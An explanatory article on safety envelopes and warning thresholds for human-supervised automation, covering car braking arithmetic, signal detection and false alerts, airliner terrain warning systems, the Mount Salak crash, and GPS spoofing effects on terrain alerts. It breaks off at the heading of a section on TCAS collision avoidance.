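# Safety envelopes and warning systems for human-supervised autonomous decision-making

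## What a safety envelope is and how a warning threshold is set

A safety envelope is the set of states from which a system can still reach safety with the control it has left. A state is everything that affects the outcome at a given moment. A car's state is mainly its speed and its distance from the obstacle ahead. An aircraft's state also includes its height, its heading and the shape of the ground below. Engineers apply the idea to aircraft, cars, ships and robots, and more recently to software agents that operate computers.

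Most of these machines have a supervisor, a person who watches the automated system and may intervene, such as a pilot, driver, air traffic controller or computer user. Supervisors often cannot see the edge of the envelope, because cloud hides it or because finding it takes a calculation that nobody can do in the two seconds available. Designers therefore add warning systems, which estimate how near the edge is and alert the supervisor, and automatic protections, which act when the supervisor does not. Both need a threshold, the point at which the alert sounds or the machine takes over. The threshold must be far enough from the danger to leave time to act, but setting it too far out produces alerts for dangers that never arrive.

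### Three boundaries

A safety envelope excludes states in which nothing has gone wrong yet but failure can no longer be avoided. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall but cannot stop in time. The tutorial distinguishes the "constraint set", all the states that break no safety rule at this moment, from the "safe set", a part of the constraint set that the system never leaves once inside. If the state x(t₀) is in the safe set, then so is x(t) for every later time t. The largest safe set that any available control could achieve is called the viability kernel, and it is the strict mathematical form of the safety envelope.

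A safe set always belongs to a particular controller. Worn brakes shrink it, and so does a slow driver. That leaves three boundaries to keep apart:

- The boundary of harm, where the car touches the wall.
- The boundary of recovery, the last point at which the recovery manoeuvre still works. A recovery manoeuvre is the prepared action that returns the system to safety, such as full braking in a car or a wings-level pull-up in an aircraft.
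- The boundary of warning, further out by however far the system travels while a human notices the alert, decides and moves.

The recovery boundary for a car on a straight road can be calculated with one line of arithmetic, but for an aircraft among mountains it can be infeasible to calculate exactly. Hobbs and colleagues describe a method in which the designer picks one backup manoeuvre in advance, and the computer simulates it from the present state and checks that it ends somewhere known to be safe. This tends to understate the envelope, since another manoeuvre might have worked where the chosen one fails, but understating it is safer than overstating it.

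### A car and a stationary object

Take a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary object, with brakes that can slow it by 6 m/s every second. From speed v and deceleration a, the stopping distance is v²/2a, here 900/12 = 75 m. That is the recovery boundary if the brakes bite at once. Nobody brakes at once, so each controller needs extra room equal to its delay t multiplied by the speed:

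distance needed = v·t + v²/2a

A human who needs 1.5 s to react covers 45 m before braking starts, and so needs the warning at 120 m from the obstacle. An automatic brake with an assumed delay of 0.3 s covers only 9 m and can be triggered as late as 84 m. Engineers often express such thresholds as time to collision, the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed. The human's threshold is 4.0 s and the machine's is 2.8 s. *Analytic Assessment of Collision Avoidance Systems and Driver Dynamic Performance* (McLaughlin, 2007) reports that the algorithms in real car collision-avoidance systems also combine sensor readings with assumptions about how quickly the driver will respond and how hard the car will brake.

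Each of those inputs can be wrong. If the sensor may overstate the distance by 5 m, the system has to act when the reading is 5 m larger than the sum above. If the car may be going 1 m/s faster than measured, the extra distance is greater still, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A designer who wants to cover the bad cases moves both thresholds outward:

| Allowance | Automatic brake acts at | Human warned at |
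|---|---|---|
| No error | 84 m | 120 m |
| Distance may be overstated by 5 m | 89 m | 125 m |
| Speed may be understated by 1 m/s | 89.4 m | 126.6 m |
| Both errors together | 94.4 m | 131.6 m |
| Wet road, braking at only 4 m/s² | 121.5 m | 157.5 m |

On the wet road, the automatic brake has to act earlier than a human driver would need a warning on a dry road, because poor grip adds more to the stopping distance than the brake's faster reaction saves.

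A weakness of such margins is that they are fixed in advance. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues argue in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that a fixed tolerance does not account for unpredictable situations or for noisy and missing inputs. Their example is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and avoids obstacles by sonar. Its safety proof assumes that the measured distance to an obstacle is always within some bound ε of the true distance. Murky water can break that assumption, and the vehicle cannot detect this directly because it never observes the true distance. Ruchkin and colleagues propose that the machine continuously estimate the probability that its assumptions still hold. Theirs is a position paper without results, but it shows that the size of the error is itself a guess, which the table leaves out.

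The driver's 1.5 s reaction time is no more certain. It comes from a much-cited 2000 review by Green. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula et al., 2016) restates the review's values: 0.70 to 0.75 s for an event the driver fully anticipates, 1.25 s for something unexpected but common, such as brake lights ahead, and 1.5 s for a surprise. In the example, these times put the warning boundary at about 97, 112 and 120 m. They are also typical values, so a threshold based on them warns slower drivers too late. A driver who takes 2.5 s to react to a warning at 120 m starts to brake with 45 m left and hits the object at about 19 m/s.

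Many supervisors are not at the controls. Fjørtoft and Rødseth, in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, reduce the problem to two times. The maximum response time runs from when the automation asks for help until the operator can give a correct response. The response deadline is the shortest time that may pass between when the automation detects a problem and when it must start a fallback procedure. They suggest, as indicative figures only, a response time under 10 seconds for someone already overseeing the ship, under 2 minutes for someone at the control position but busy with other work, and under 10 minutes for someone who may be asleep elsewhere on board.

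A warning is useful only if the response time is shorter than the deadline. Suppose the car's radar first picks up the object at 100 m. The automatic brake must act at 84 m, so the deadline is about half a second, and a driver who needs 1.5 s cannot meet it. No warning threshold can fix this, so the system needs better detection, a lower speed or an automatic response. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) conclude more generally in *The Safety of Autonomy* that where handing control back to a human is impracticable or unethical, an autonomous system has to stay safe even outside the conditions its designers intended.

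### What should trigger the alert

The braking calculation assumes that the warning should wait until escape is about to become impossible, but designers have made other choices. Winder and Kuchar (2000), in *Generalized Philosophy of Alerting with Applications for Parallel Approach Collision Prevention*, compared three systems for the same hazard, in which one of two aircraft landing side by side on parallel runways strays towards the other.

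The Precision Runway Monitor, which air traffic controllers use on the ground, marks a strip of forbidden airspace between the two approach paths. An aircraft that enters the strip sets off an alert whether or not it threatens another aircraft. A NASA design for the cockpit instead projects the flight paths forward and alerts when they lead to a near collision within a set time. A third design, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, simulates the threatened aircraft escaping in a climbing turn against many possible paths of the intruder, and alerts only when the probability of a collision during that escape reaches 0.001.

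The rule about forbidden airspace is simple enough for everyone to understand why an alert came. The NASA approach gives some confidence that the danger is real but no assurance that an escape will still work. The MIT approach, which the car example also follows, fixes the level of safety but gives up direct control over unnecessary alerts. An escape can become marginal even when no collision was going to happen, as when a driver closes on a parked lorry but intends to change lanes. Winder and Kuchar think that none of these principles is likely to be enough alone, and that designers do better to combine them from the start than to begin with one and add parts of the others later.

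All predictions also become less accurate the further ahead they reach. A warning to a human needs a longer forecast than an automatic action does, 4.0 s compared with 2.8 s in the car, and more can change in the extra time. Much of the case for automatic protection is that it can act later, when the danger is clearer.

### Hits, misses and false alerts

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of telling a signal from noise, sorts every moment of a warning system's life by whether danger was present and whether an alert sounded:

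| | Danger present | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Hit | False alert |
| No alert | Miss | Correct silence |

Sorting events into hits and false alerts is less clear-cut in practice. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, point out that most real signals vary with context and over time, and propose that an event may count partly as a hit and partly as a false alert. Winder and Kuchar add that once an alert has sounded and the pilot has turned away, nobody can observe what would have happened without the alert.

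Moving the warning threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describes this trade-off for cars. An earlier alert gives the driver more time but is more often unnecessary, because the sensor may have erred or the hazard may clear by itself. Baier, in *Evaluating human machine interfaces*, describes the extreme case, where treating everything as dangerous misses no danger but misclassifies every safe case. Moving the threshold doesn't change how well the system can tell danger from safety, which improves only with a better sensor or a better prediction. Kuchar (1997), in *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles*, turned the trade-off into a design tool by plotting a curve of unnecessary alerts against collisions for a given sensor, vehicle and human response. The designer chooses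 a point on the curve, and a better sensor shifts the whole curve.

### Why most alerts can be false in a good system

Suppose danger arises on 1 flight in 100,000, and a warning system detects 99% of the dangers and gives a false alert on 1 safe flight in 10,000. Over ten million flights, 100 are dangerous, and the system catches 99 of them. The other 9,999,900 flights are safe, and they produce about 1,000 false alerts. Of about 1,100 alerts, 99 are real, or 9%.

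That share is the predictive value of an alert. With p for the rate of danger, d for the detection rate and f for the rate of false alerts on safe flights, the formula is

predictive value = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Better detection would hardly change the predictive value. A system that caught all 100 dangers would still have a predictive value of 9%, because the 1,000 false alerts would remain. A higher rate of danger would raise it much more. If the same equipment flew where danger arose on 1 flight in 1,000, about 91% of its alerts would be real. A test programme full of staged dangers can therefore make a system's alerts look far more believable than they will seem to a crew in ordinary service.

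Limiting false alerts to one in 10,000 flights also requires a very low error rate per check. A system that makes an independent check every second of a two-hour flight makes 7,200 checks per flight, so it can give a false alert on no more than about one check in 72 million.

Raising the threshold improves the predictive value, but the system then detects fewer real dangers. If the system combines its readings into a single danger score, and the scores of safe and dangerous flights each follow a bell curve, the two curves must be about six standard deviations apart to match the performance in the example. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation then reduces false alerts from 1 in 10,000 safe flights to about 1 in a million and increases the predictive value from 9% to 90%, while detection falls from 99% to 90%. Over ten million flights, crews receive about 990 fewer false alerts,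 and the system misses nine more real dangers.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. If a false alert leads to a climb and a second approach, and a missed alert leads to a crash, then the lower threshold seems better, even with ten false alerts for each real one. But this holds only if crews keep obeying an alarm that is wrong ten times out of eleven, and people often do not.

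### False alerts and nuisance alerts

*Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for designers of airliner cockpits, defines a false alert as one caused by a failure of the alerting system, including its sensor. A nuisance alert is inappropriate or unnecessary in the circumstances, even though the system is "functioning as designed." For systems that forecast, it makes sense to use a broader definition and count an alert as false whenever the danger does not exist, whether the cause is a fault, wrong data or a wrong prediction.

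In the car, a radar echo from a metal plate in the road would produce a false alert. A warning at 120 m is a nuisance alert if the driver is already watching the obstacle and could safely wait until 97 m. In that case the system measured everything correctly but had no information about what the driver knew. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, make nearly the same distinction between car warnings. They define false alarms as random activations that the driver cannot interpret, and unnecessary alarms as those triggered by situations that the algorithm classifies as hazardous but the driver does not.

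Reducing false alerts requires better sensors, cross-checks between sensors or better predictions. Designers usually handle nuisance alerts with an inhibit, a rule that silences an alert in stated conditions. The FAA recommends inhibits where an alert would be unnecessary, where several alerts with a common origin can be merged into one, and where the distraction would be a hazard. It also asks for analyses and tests showing that silencing or delaying an alert does not harm safety, since a rule that removes nuisance alerts in ordinary cases can also silence an alert that matters.

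### From informing to taking over

Systems that detect the same danger may respond to it with very different degrees of authority. The braking car could have any of these:

| Response | In the car | Who can override whom |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | A display shows the distance to the obstacle | Nobody; the driver decides everything |
| Warn | An alarm sounds | The driver may ignore it |
| Advise a specific action | A voice commands "brake" | The driver may refuse |
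| Act unless vetoed | The car brakes, and pressing the accelerator cancels it | The driver can override the machine |
| Act regardless | The car brakes whatever the driver does | The machine overrides the driver |

Cockpit alerts have grades within the lower part of this ladder. In the FAA's scheme, a caution, shown in amber or yellow, requires the crew's immediate awareness and a less urgent response. A warning, shown in red, requires both immediate awareness and an immediate response. Both must reach the crew through at least two senses, and the most urgent warnings use dedicated words or sounds so that pilots can tell what is wrong without looking elsewhere.

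A false alert from a machine that only warns takes up the supervisor's attention, but a competent supervisor can discard it. If the machine acts on the false alert instead, it makes an unwanted manoeuvre, which nobody can stop at the highest level of autonomy. However, the higher levels do better when the human responds late or not at all.

A veto is also less useful than it seems when time is short. If the car announces that it is about to brake and gives the driver 1.5 s to object, it has to make the announcement at 129 m, which is earlier than a plain warning would have to come. The car can avoid this early announcement by braking at 84 m and letting the driver cancel the braking afterwards, but then the driver is judging an action already under way. The system also needs a rule for what to do if the human doesn't respond. Fjørtoft and Rødseth cite Inagaki and Sheridan's 2019 criticism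 of the standard scale for self-driving cars. Inagaki and Sheridan argued that the definition of the level where the car drives and the human takes over on request should state that the car brings itself to a condition of minimum risk if the human fails to respond in time.

Regulators divide authority in a similar way, but for whole systems rather than single moments. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines three levels in its guidance on machine learning. At Level 1, the system supports a human who makes every decision and takes every action. At Level 2, the system may choose and carry out actions, but the human keeps full oversight and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority, either under remote monitoring or with no human involved. These levels match the ladder only loosely, since an emergency brake that nobody can cancel may hold authority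 for two seconds in a car that a human otherwise drives. EASA (2026) released a draft for comment that extends the guidance to Level 3.

A place on such a scale shows who has authority, but not whether that person can use it. The driver with half a second to respond, for example, has the right to override but not enough time to do so. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Response to Kaber*, accept that models of this kind may not describe how operators of complex systems actually behave. In a 2026 summary of its approach, EASA says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and that the role has to be workable, with training, alerts and a means of override and recovery.

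## Ground-proximity warnings in airliners

Controlled flight into terrain is a crash in which a working aircraft under its crew's control flies unintentionally into the ground, water or an obstacle. Such crashes killed hundreds of people in the late 1960s. Uniting Aviation's *Aviation Safety*, by an officer of the United Nations aviation agency ICAO, describes a study that found a warning of approaching ground would have let pilots avoid most of them. The Canadian engineer Don Bateman developed the ground proximity warning system to give this warning. Young (2025), in *80 Years of Aviation Safety*, cites a December 1972 crash as one that made the need clear. An airliner near Miami descended into the Everglades while its crew worked on a landing-gear fault and did not notice that the autopilot had disconnected. The FAA made the system compulsory for US airlines in 1974, and ICAO required it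 on large airliners built after 1 July 1979.

### The radio altimeter and the five modes

A terrain warning depends on the aircraft's height above the ground. A radio altimeter measures this directly by sending radio waves straight down and timing the echo. An ordinary altimeter converts air pressure into height above a reference such as sea level, and it reads wrongly if the pilot enters the wrong pressure setting. To turn that reading into height above the ground, a computer would need the aircraft's position and a map of the terrain, but airliners in 1974 had no satellite receivers or digital maps of the world.

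Bateman's system combined that height with other readings, such as airspeed and the position of the wheels and flaps, in separate tests called modes. Honeywell's *Mark V and Mark VII EGPWS Pilot’s Guide* (2011) covers later equipment that still contains the five original modes:

| Mode | What triggers it | Spoken alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The aircraft is descending too fast for its height | "Sinkrate", then "Pull up" |
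| 2 | The measured height is shrinking too fast, usually because the ground is rising | "Terrain", then "Pull up" |
| 3 | The aircraft loses height after take-off or after abandoning a landing | "Don't sink" |
| 4 | The aircraft is low without wheels and flaps set for landing. With both up, the limit is 500 ft at speeds up to 190 knots, rising to 1,000 ft at 250 knots | "Too low" followed by "terrain", "gear" or "flaps" |
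| 5 | The aircraft is below the radio beam that marks the approach path, and under 1,000 ft | "Glideslope" |

Modes 1 and 2 each have two boundaries. Crossing the outer one produces a caution, and crossing the inner one produces a warning that repeats until the aircraft leaves the envelope. The Mode 5 alert starts at half volume and becomes louder if the aircraft strays further below the glideslope beam near the ground.

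Pilots respond to a "Pull up" warning with a recovery manoeuvre that they practise in simulators. They level the wings, apply full power and raise the nose to about 20 degrees above the horizon. The warning system cannot perform the manoeuvre itself, unlike the automatic recovery systems on some fighter jets.

### Why the first system failed in front of a mountain

A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height above only the ground directly below it. As the ground rises, the reading falls early enough to warn the crew of a gentle slope, but too late for a steep one.

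An airliner flying level at 240 knots, or about 405 feet per second, is 2,000 feet above a plain and approaching a 3,000-foot ridge whose face rises one foot for every two feet forward. The radio altimeter shows a steady 2,000 feet until the aircraft crosses the foot of the slope. Ten seconds and 4,000 feet later, the aircraft hits the ridge. If the face rose only one foot in ten, the aircraft would hit it 49 seconds after crossing the foot of the slope.

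Ten seconds would not be enough even for a crew that reacted at once. A steady climb at 6 degrees gains 1,000 feet in about 9,500 feet of forward travel. To clear the crest, the crew has to start climbing 3,500 feet before the foot of the slope. The recovery boundary therefore lies almost nine seconds before the radio altimeter can detect the ridge. A real crew can climb somewhat more steeply for a short time by trading speed for height, but no Mode 2 threshold could give an earlier alert. In December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, hit a mountain 13 seconds after its first terrain warning.

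The first system had a second gap, near the runway. Mode 4 stops working once the wheels and flaps are set for landing, because every normal landing brings the aircraft close to the ground. A crew that descended gently towards the ground several miles short of the runway could therefore get no alert. Bateman told the trade publication AIN that in the classic terrain accident, the aircraft comes down short of the runway during the last few hundred feet of an approach.

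### The enhanced system of 1996

Bateman's team, whose company later became part of Honeywell, closed both gaps with the enhanced ground proximity warning system. It keeps the five modes and adds a satellite position, a terrain database and a forecast of the flight path. Regulators call this class of equipment a terrain awareness and warning system.

The database holds ground heights worldwide, in finer detail around airports, where most terrain accidents happen. It also holds runways at least 3,500 feet long and, for some regions, man-made obstacles at least 100 feet high. The computer locates the aircraft on this map and projects two surfaces forward from it, which Honeywell calls ribbons. Each begins a quarter of a nautical mile wide and spreads by 3 degrees on either side, or more in a turn. If terrain in the database touches the outer ribbon, the pilots get a caution, typically 60 seconds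 before the projected impact. If it touches the inner ribbon, they get the warning "Terrain, terrain, pull up", typically 30 seconds before.

In the ridge example, the caution would come about four nautical miles from the point of impact and the warning about two. A crew that began its climb 41 seconds after the caution, or 11 seconds after the warning, would just clear the crest. At speeds above about 300 knots, later software extends the warning to as much as 60 seconds.

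Pilots can also see dangerous terrain before any alert. A cockpit map colours terrain green, yellow or red according to its height relative to the aircraft, and uses magenta where the database has no data. AIN reported that some crews had refused headings from air traffic controllers because the map showed high ground in those directions.

Bateman said that his engineers could have provided three or four minutes of warning but that pilots would then get so many nuisance alerts that "they might stop listening." T2CAS, a system from the competitor ACSS, searches further ahead, up to two minutes according to its manual, and calculates how well the particular aircraft can climb at its present weight. Honeywell's engineers instead assumed a fixed climb of about 6 degrees for every aircraft. When T2CAS calculates that a climb will not clear the terrain, it announces "Avoid terrain", which tells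 the crew that they may have to turn.

Honeywell rejected that alert because it did not trust the map enough. During early test flights over the Cascade Mountains, its pilots found a mountain 1,000 feet higher than the database showed. An aircraft climbing at 6 degrees and 240 knots takes about 23 seconds to gain 1,000 feet, so an error of that size could use up nearly all of a 30-second warning. In one revision, the engineers shifted all the terrain for one country in the database because the original map used a different reference for location. A turn advised on bad data could lead an aircraft into a mountain, and Honeywell's Steve Johnson argued that levelling the wings and climbing gave the best chance of escape.

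### Narrowing the envelope near runways

An aircraft has to descend toward the ground to land, so a fixed 60-second forecast would produce an alert on every flight. The enhanced system therefore shortens its forecast as the aircraft approaches a runway and reduces how far below the aircraft it searches.

The designers added a terrain clearance floor to protect against landing short. This is a minimum height that depends on distance from the nearest runway and applies even with wheels and flaps down. The floor is 700 feet above the ground at 15 nautical miles from the runway and 400 feet between 12 and 4 miles, then slopes down towards the runway. The protected area must stop short of the runway by a margin that allows for errors in position. This margin was half a mile to two miles in early versions, but later software cuts it to a quarter of a mile when it has accurate data for both aircraft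 and runway.

At Zacatecas in Mexico, a Mexicana Airbus A319 without the newer software struck power lines 0.6 nautical miles from the runway. FlightGlobal reported that the crew received no alert. The older floor ended a mile from the runway because the designers wanted to avoid nuisance alerts closer in.

Other adjustments depend on the situation. At airports where normal approaches pass close to hills, stored profiles make some modes less sensitive. An airliner that crosses 1,000 feet above another in a holding pattern can get a false height reading off the lower aircraft, so the software lowers the Mode 4 limit to 800 feet when the reading jumps suddenly. Honeywell also reduced the upper limit of Mode 2 when the look-ahead function is working, first to 1,250 feet and later to 950, on the grounds that the forecast now covered the danger. Pilots can turn off the forecast and the floor with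 a switch, which leaves the basic modes running.

### Accident rates before and after

Honeywell's engineers estimated the risk of a terrain accident at about one in a million flights with no warning system, one in three million with the basic system and one in 30 million with the enhanced one. These estimates give the enhanced system a risk ratio (the risk with it divided by the risk with no warning system) of about 0.03. AIN reported the estimates seven years after the enhanced system entered service, and said that aircraft carrying it had made 60 million flights without a terrain accident.

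At the estimated rates, 60 million flights would produce 60 accidents with no system, 20 with the basic system and two with the enhanced one. Zero accidents with the enhanced system is far too few to be luck if it were no better than the basic one. But this does not establish AIN's suggestion that the system had a lower accident rate than the estimated one in 30 million flights, because with a true average of two accidents, there would still be none about one time in seven. The comparison also assumes that the aircraft were otherwise alike, and airlines that bought the equipment early may well have had newer aircraft, better training and safer airports.

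*Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* (Potter, 2006), a final report to a US aviation safety team, called the technology "a stunning success." Longer-term data are consistent with a large effect. An Airbus analysis cited by both Young and Uniting Aviation found that the rate of terrain accidents fell by a factor of seven over the two decades to 2017. An earlier Dutch study of 156 terrain accidents between 1988 and 1994 found that 75% of the aircraft had no warning system. We can't calculate a risk ratio from that figure alone, because we would also need to know how many flights unequipped aircraft made.

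The most detailed recent count is in the *Controlled Flight Into Terrain Accident Analysis Report* (2018) from IATA, the airlines' international trade association. It lists 47 terrain accidents involving commercial aircraft of at least 5,700 kg from 2008 to 2017, 42 of them fatal, with 892 deaths. Terrain accidents made up 6% of all accidents in the decade but 28% of the fatal ones. There were eight in 2008, ten in 2011 and one a year from 2015 to 2017. The rate fell from 0.24 per million flights in 2008 to 0.02 in 2017. In February 2025, Young still used this decade as IATA's most recent ten-year set.

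New installations probably explain only part of that later fall. The FAA had already required most turbine aircraft to carry the newer equipment from March 2005, and the basic system was three decades old. IATA credits warning systems with the reduction but lists many other possible contributors, including better aircraft design, pilot training, approach lighting, radar warnings to controllers and approaches with vertical guidance. These improvements arrived over the same years and often on the same aircraft. Turboprops had 33 of the 47 accidents and jets had 14, so a shift in the mix of aircraft could change the total even if no individual aircraft became safer. Separating these effects would require comparing similar aircraft on similar routes with and without the system, but nearly all flights now have it.

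### False alerts and the crews' response

The UK Civil Aviation Authority once estimated that British crews could expect about 26 terrain alerts per million flights, with seven false alerts for every genuine one. At that ratio, about three alerts per million flights would be genuine, or roughly 12% of the total. FlightGlobal reported the estimate together with Honeywell's analysis of 500,000 flights in 2005, which suggested up to 60 warnings per million departures. The regulator feared that false alerts would make crews slower to respond to a genuine one.

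Even so, the alerts were rare. A pilot who makes 18,000 flights in a career would expect about half an alert at the British rate and about one at Honeywell's. Most pilots would therefore have had few false terrain alerts, if any, and any distrust would have come mainly from training, colleagues or the equipment's reputation. Bateman blamed database errors for about two thirds of the unwanted warnings and said that free updates would fix much of the problem. He also recommended calculating altitude using satellite data, because this removed errors caused by air pressure and temperature.

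These counts are two decades old and predate widespread interference with satellite signals. Newer figures cover the interference but not the alerts it causes.

IATA also examined how crews responded in 51 accidents and incidents from 2008 to 2017 whose descriptions mentioned a terrain warning system:

| What happened | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crew responded properly | 20 | 39% |
| Crew did not respond adequately, in time or in the right way | 24 | 47% |
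| The system gave no warning | 3 | 6% |
| Aircraft lacked the system or its latest version | 4 | 8% |

Crews failed to respond adequately in 55% of the 44 events in which a warning sounded. This figure overstates how often pilots fail to respond, because a crew that pulls up promptly may never appear in an accident or incident database. Not every failure involved distrust. In one event, the pilot tried to respond but struggled to control the aircraft. One of the three systems that gave no warning had been switched off, and the pilot of that aircraft was one of several known to pull the system's circuit breaker to stop nuisance alerts.

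A correct response can also come too late. IATA describes a cargo aircraft with outdated warning software that crashed short of a runway in 2013. The system issued a "sink rate" alert when the aircraft was about 250 feet above the ground and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. The captain reduced the descent, but the aircraft hit trees about eight seconds later. The "too low terrain" alert came one second after that.

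### Mount Salak, 9 May 2012

A Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight from Jakarta hit Mount Salak 38 seconds after its first terrain warning, killing all 45 people on board. The Indonesian National Transportation Safety Committee's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2012) found no fault in the aircraft or its warning system. The captain, a test pilot with more than 10,000 flying hours, had supervised the certification tests of this model's terrain warnings and taken part in nine of the test flights.

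The crew had asked to descend from 10,000 to 6,000 feet, and the controller agreed. The published minimum altitude was 6,900 feet close to the airport and 13,200 feet further out, where the aircraft crashed. The controller was handling 13 other aircraft without an assistant, and his screen wrongly listed the airliner as a Sukhoi fighter. His radar system could have warned him of an aircraft too close to terrain, but nobody had entered the terrain data for the area around Mount Salak.

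The aircraft began a circle in patchy cloud while still descending. While it faced north-east, the captain showed the terrain display to a potential customer in the cockpit and said there was no problem with terrain. The guest agreed that the land was flat, which was true in that direction. The captain had already set a heading of 174 degrees. A conversation about fuel consumption followed. The pilots were discussing whether to circle again or return to the airport when the aircraft reached 174 degrees, stopped turning and flew towards the mountains, apparently without the crew noticing.

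The aircraft carried T2CAS. In straight flight its forecast spreads only 1.5 degrees either side of the track, so that hills off to the side do not cause nuisance alerts. When investigators recreated the flight in a simulator, the dangerous ground appeared between headings of 190 and 230 degrees, to the right of the aircraft's track. That would explain why the first warning came only when the captain began a right turn and the forecast swept round with it. The last 38 seconds went as follows:

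| Seconds after first warning | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | "Terrain ahead, pull up" |
| 2–8 | "Avoid terrain", six times; the co-pilot asks, "What is that?" |
| 10 | The captain switches off the terrain forecast and says, "may be ... data base" |
| 24 | Last moment at which a recovery could still succeed, according to the simulator tests |
| 31 | A separate system warns that the landing gear is not down; the captain moves the control stick and the autopilot disconnects |
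| 38 | Impact |

When the captain switched off the warning, the crew still had 14 seconds in which a correct pull-up would have saved the aircraft, but the two pilots said nothing for about 20 seconds. The basic modes kept running, but they rely on a radio altimeter. The aircraft hit a slope of about 85 degrees, and a radio altimeter gives almost no notice of ground that steep.

The captain's explanation was wrong, but it had some basis. Databases did contain errors, and the T2CAS manual allowed pilots to inhibit the forecast if they doubted its reliability. The investigators concluded that the captain dismissed the alarm mainly because the crew did not know about the mountains around them. A pilot who is certain that the land is flat puts the chance of danger near zero in the predictive-value formula, so even an accurate alarm looks false. Laboratory experiments on false alarms test a different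 cause, repeated exposure to them, and the recordings from this flight give no sign of that. A safer procedure would have been to climb before questioning the database.

### False positions from jamming and spoofing

The enhanced system's dependence on satellites has since created a new source of false alerts. Jamming blocks satellite signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones that give a receiver the wrong position, altitude or time. IFALPA (2025), the international pilots' federation, explains that the terrain forecast uses the raw satellite position. The warning computer may therefore search the wrong part of the map even when the aircraft's other navigation sensors are correct. It may then warn of a mountain that is not nearby, or fail to warn of one directly ahead.

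A false satellite altitude could plausibly cause false alerts too, although Bateman recommended satellite-based altitude as a remedy for them. This altitude blends several measurements, but according to Honeywell's 2011 guide, the computer judges whether each is reasonable by comparing it with the satellite reading. If a spoofed reading passes as accurate, the computer could reject the correct pressure reading and keep the false one.

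Pilots have heard "Pull up" warnings at cruising altitude, far above any terrain. Hunt's CNN report, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, describes such warnings on routes near the Middle East, the Baltic and the Black Sea. In one case, on 27 July 2025, a Boeing 737-800 near Tel Aviv lost both satellite receivers and its crew received a false "Pull up", according to an Aviation Herald report relayed in the RNT Foundation's *“PULL UP, PULL UP!” yet again*.

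Obeying a false warning can itself be dangerous. According to an EASA safety bulletin, some false warnings have led to steep climbs that the crew had not coordinated with air traffic control. Where controllers separate aircraft vertically by 1,000 feet, a climb of 3,000 feet per minute closes that gap in 20 seconds. The bulletin adds that "Pull up" takes priority over traffic alerts, so a warning about another aircraft may sound only after it. A presentation at a September workshop (ICAO, 2026) ranked these climbs as the most severe threat from satellite interference.

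The full scale of spoofing is uncertain. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), summarising an Aviation Week article, gives EASA's figure of about 6,000 incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. It also quotes a belief that the true number is 50 times the number reported, which would be about 300,000. Neither figure shows how many incidents led to a terrain alert. In the United States, the business aviation association NBAA (2026) asks operators to report which equipment was affected and what the crew did, which could help fill this gap.

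A 2024 industry workgroup, whose findings ICAO published, considered the degraded terrain warning its greatest safety concern. The warning system may keep malfunctioning after the satellite signal returns. A crew that leaves a conflict zone with every other instrument working may therefore begin its descent hours later with a terrain forecast that is still wrong. The workgroup also described a growing tendency to treat this risk as normal.

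The advice to crews is meant to limit false alerts while keeping protection near the ground. *GPS Spoofing Crew Guidance*, also from 2024, tells crews to inhibit the look-ahead function at cruising altitude if their airline has an approved procedure for this. It also warns that removing satellite data from the flight management computer, which navigates the aircraft, does not protect the terrain warning. Garmin's *Suspected Spoofing* (2026), part of a cockpit equipment manual, lets pilots inhibit nuisance terrain alerts when they suspect spoofing.

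Inhibiting the forecast adds little risk at cruising altitude, where few mountains reach, but the crew must remember to restore it before descending and judge whether to trust it. Without it, they have roughly the protection available in 1974, which was weak when the aircraft was approaching steep ground. If the forecast stays on but uses a false position that passes the computer's checks, even the older layer may be weaker than it was, because Honeywell lowered the Mode 2 limit on the assumption that the forecast worked.

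Newer equipment aims to deal with the false signals themselves. In 2026 Honeywell Aerospace's *EGPWS continues to evolve after 30 years* presented the Mark V-A, a replacement for the Mark V with better resistance to jamming and spoofing. The company gives no figures for how many false alerts the new unit prevents or how often it still misses real terrain. Honeywell is winding down support for the older units and planning upgrades with their operators. Crews will depend on the inhibit procedures until the new equipment is installed in their aircraft.

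## Mid-air collision avoidance: from fixed time thresholds to computed decisions

Unlike a terrain warning system, which compares an aircraft's path with stationary ground, a collision-avoidance system must account for a second aircraft that is moving and whose crew may also take evasive action. The two aircraft can still collide if both climb, so their maneuvers must be compatible.

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) as a last resort for preventing mid-air collisions when controllers and pilots have failed to keep aircraft apart. It works independently of air traffic control. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) traces its history through three collisions in the United States: over the Grand Canyon in 1956 (128 deaths), San Diego in 1978 (144 deaths) and Cerritos, California, in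 1986 (82 deaths). After the Cerritos collision, Congress made the system compulsory for larger passenger aircraft. ICAO required it worldwide from 2003.

By the early 1970s, manufacturers had built collision-avoidance systems that worked in staged encounters. According to the FAA's 2011 booklet on TCAS II, the agency and the airlines concluded that the systems would produce too many unnecessary alarms in crowded airspace near airports, and that crews would stop believing them. The systems also protected an aircraft only against others with the same equipment.

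### How TCAS II measures the danger

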